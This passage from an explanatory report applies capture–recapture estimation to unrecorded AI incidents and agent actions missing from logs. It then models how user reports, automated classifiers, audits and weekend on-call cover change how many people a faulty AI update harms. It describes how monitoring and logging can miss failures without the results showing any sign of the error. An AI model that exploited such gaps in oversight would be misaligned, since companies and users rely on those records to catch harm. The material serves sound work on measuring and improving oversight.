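That number is rough because it depends on an overlap of only ten incidents. For small numbers, *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* adds one to each count before calculating, then subtracts one from the result. This gives 282 incidents, with a plausible range of about 150 to 410. Matching errors also affect the estimate. If staff missed five of the ten matches, the simple formula would give 600.

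*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) checked the method against deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labor inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists. From these counts, the method gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. A search of four registers also found 246. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265 and all four may have missed some deaths.

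The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Linked sources produce too much overlap, which makes the estimate too low. In Canada, a laboratory that confirms a case of whooping cough often triggers the official report itself, as *Under-reporting of pertussis in Ontario* explains. An AI company would create the same problem if its auditors chose conversations partly because users had complained about them. If the overlap rose from 10 to 20, the estimate would fall from 300 to 150.

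Sources can also be linked simply because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Suppose 100 incidents occur in English and 200 in languages that few staff can read:

| | Actual incidents | Found by reports | Found by audits | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Other languages | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 50 | 20.5 |

The formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 20.5, or about 146 incidents, less than half the real number. Almost all the missing ones are in the neglected languages. Estimating each group separately would fix this in principle, but an overlap of zero or one incident is too small to give a useful estimate.

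A third source lets analysts check for some links between sources, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. Adding a source doesn't help estimate incidents that no source can detect.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. In live tests where the logging software lost records by itself, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when the method used a separate record of what the agents had changed, but in only 10 without it. Another 23 runs were excluded because of problems with their records. In a simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that this separate record couldn't show. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but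 it barely widened, so nothing in the result revealed the error.

Public AI incident databases would be poor sources for this calculation because they rely on the press and, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes, overrepresent large English-speaking companies. Two databases that draw on the same news would overlap heavily, which would make it look as if few incidents had been missed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, warns that its counts can't show how common such failures are.

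### A faulty update on a Friday evening

In an illustrative scenario, a company releases a faulty update at 6 p.m. on a Friday that harms 100 people an hour. One percent of them report it immediately, and the company opens an incident after five reports, which takes five hours on average. Once someone starts work on the incident, deciding what to do takes two hours and the rollback takes one. The office is open from 9 to 5 on weekdays. An on-call employee answers within half an hour. Automated detection, if the company has it, also takes half an hour.

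| Arrangement | Work starts | Fault ends | Duration | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, office hours only | Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, noon | 66 hours | 6,600 |
| Reports, someone on call | Friday, 11:30 p.m. | Saturday, 2:30 a.m. | 8.5 hours | 850 |
| Automated detection, someone on call | Friday, 7 p.m. | Friday, 10 p.m. | 4 hours | 400 |
| Automated detection, nobody on duty | Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, noon | 66 hours | 6,600 |

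Automated detection prevents no harm if staff don't act on the alert until Monday, unless the software can start the rollback itself. In that case, the fault would end after an hour and a half and harm 150 people, though false alarms would sometimes undo a good update.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows how many people the fault harms when one input changes and the rest stay the same. In the last column, the company has both automated detection and user reports.

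| Change | Reports, office hours only | Reports, someone on call | Automated detection, someone on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,600 | 850 | 400 |
| 10% of people report | 6,600 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.1% of people report | 6,600 | 5,350 | 400 |
| People report a week late | 23,400 | 17,650 | 400 |
| The classifier misses the fault | 6,600 | 850 | 850 |
| On-call employee answers in 5 minutes | 6,600 | 808 | 358 |
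| Deciding takes 24 hours | 8,800 | 3,050 | 2,600 |
| The rollback takes 24 hours | 8,900 | 3,150 | 2,700 |
| Release at 9 a.m. on Tuesday | 800 | 800 | 350 |
| Small language, 2 people harmed an hour | 516 | 507 | 57 |

Weekend cover makes the biggest difference for an obvious fault released on a Friday evening. Releasing on Tuesday morning instead helps about as much and needs no extra staff.

Detection matters more when users barely notice a fault. With a reporting rate of 0.1%, having someone on call reduces the number harmed only from 6,600 to 5,350, because that person spends most of the weekend waiting for a fifth report. If people report a week late, an on-call person prevents only about a quarter of the harm. A classifier solves both problems if it recognizes this kind of fault. It doesn't need to catch every case, because the fault affects 50 people in the first half hour and a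 few flags may be enough. High recall matters far more when the danger is one person planning an attack.

If the classifier misses the fault and nobody complains, a random audit may be the only way to find it. Reading one conversation in 1,000 works like a reporting rate of 0.1%, so with someone on call the company would act after about 53.5 hours, by which time 5,350 people would have been harmed. Unlike a complaint, an audit doesn't require users to realize that anything is wrong.

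Once a company has good detection and someone on call, the decision and the rollback take three of the four remaining hours. Answering the alert in five minutes instead of 30 would spare about 42 people, while taking a day to decide would harm 2,200 more. If someone is on duty but the flag waits 24 hours in a backlog, the number of people harmed rises from 400 to about 2,750.

The small language has the lowest totals because it has so few users, but each of them is exposed for much longer. Five reports take more than ten days to arrive, and weekend cover makes almost no difference. If the classifier raises an alarm only after 50 people are affected, as in the main scenario, the alarm comes after 25 hours, and 57 people are harmed by the time the fault ends. If nobody who reads the language is available until Monday, 132 people are harmed. If the classifier doesn't work in that language at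 all, the company has to wait for reports, and about 507 people are harmed. So the company needs a working classifier first, then a reader on call.

### The missing inputs

No AI company appears to publish its reporting rate or how many reports it takes to open an incident. Companies also don't appear to publish how often their live classifiers miss harmful conversations in each language, how quickly staff answer an alert on a Sunday night, or how long they usually take to decide. The public record contains a few figures, such as OpenAI's one-hour target for reviewing some self-harm cases and its 24-hour rollback in April 2025.

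Outsiders could estimate some of the missing numbers. A large survey could give a rough reporting rate, and planted tests could show how long alerts take at different hours. Only the companies can measure how much harm their classifiers miss, because only they can draw a random sample of all conversations.
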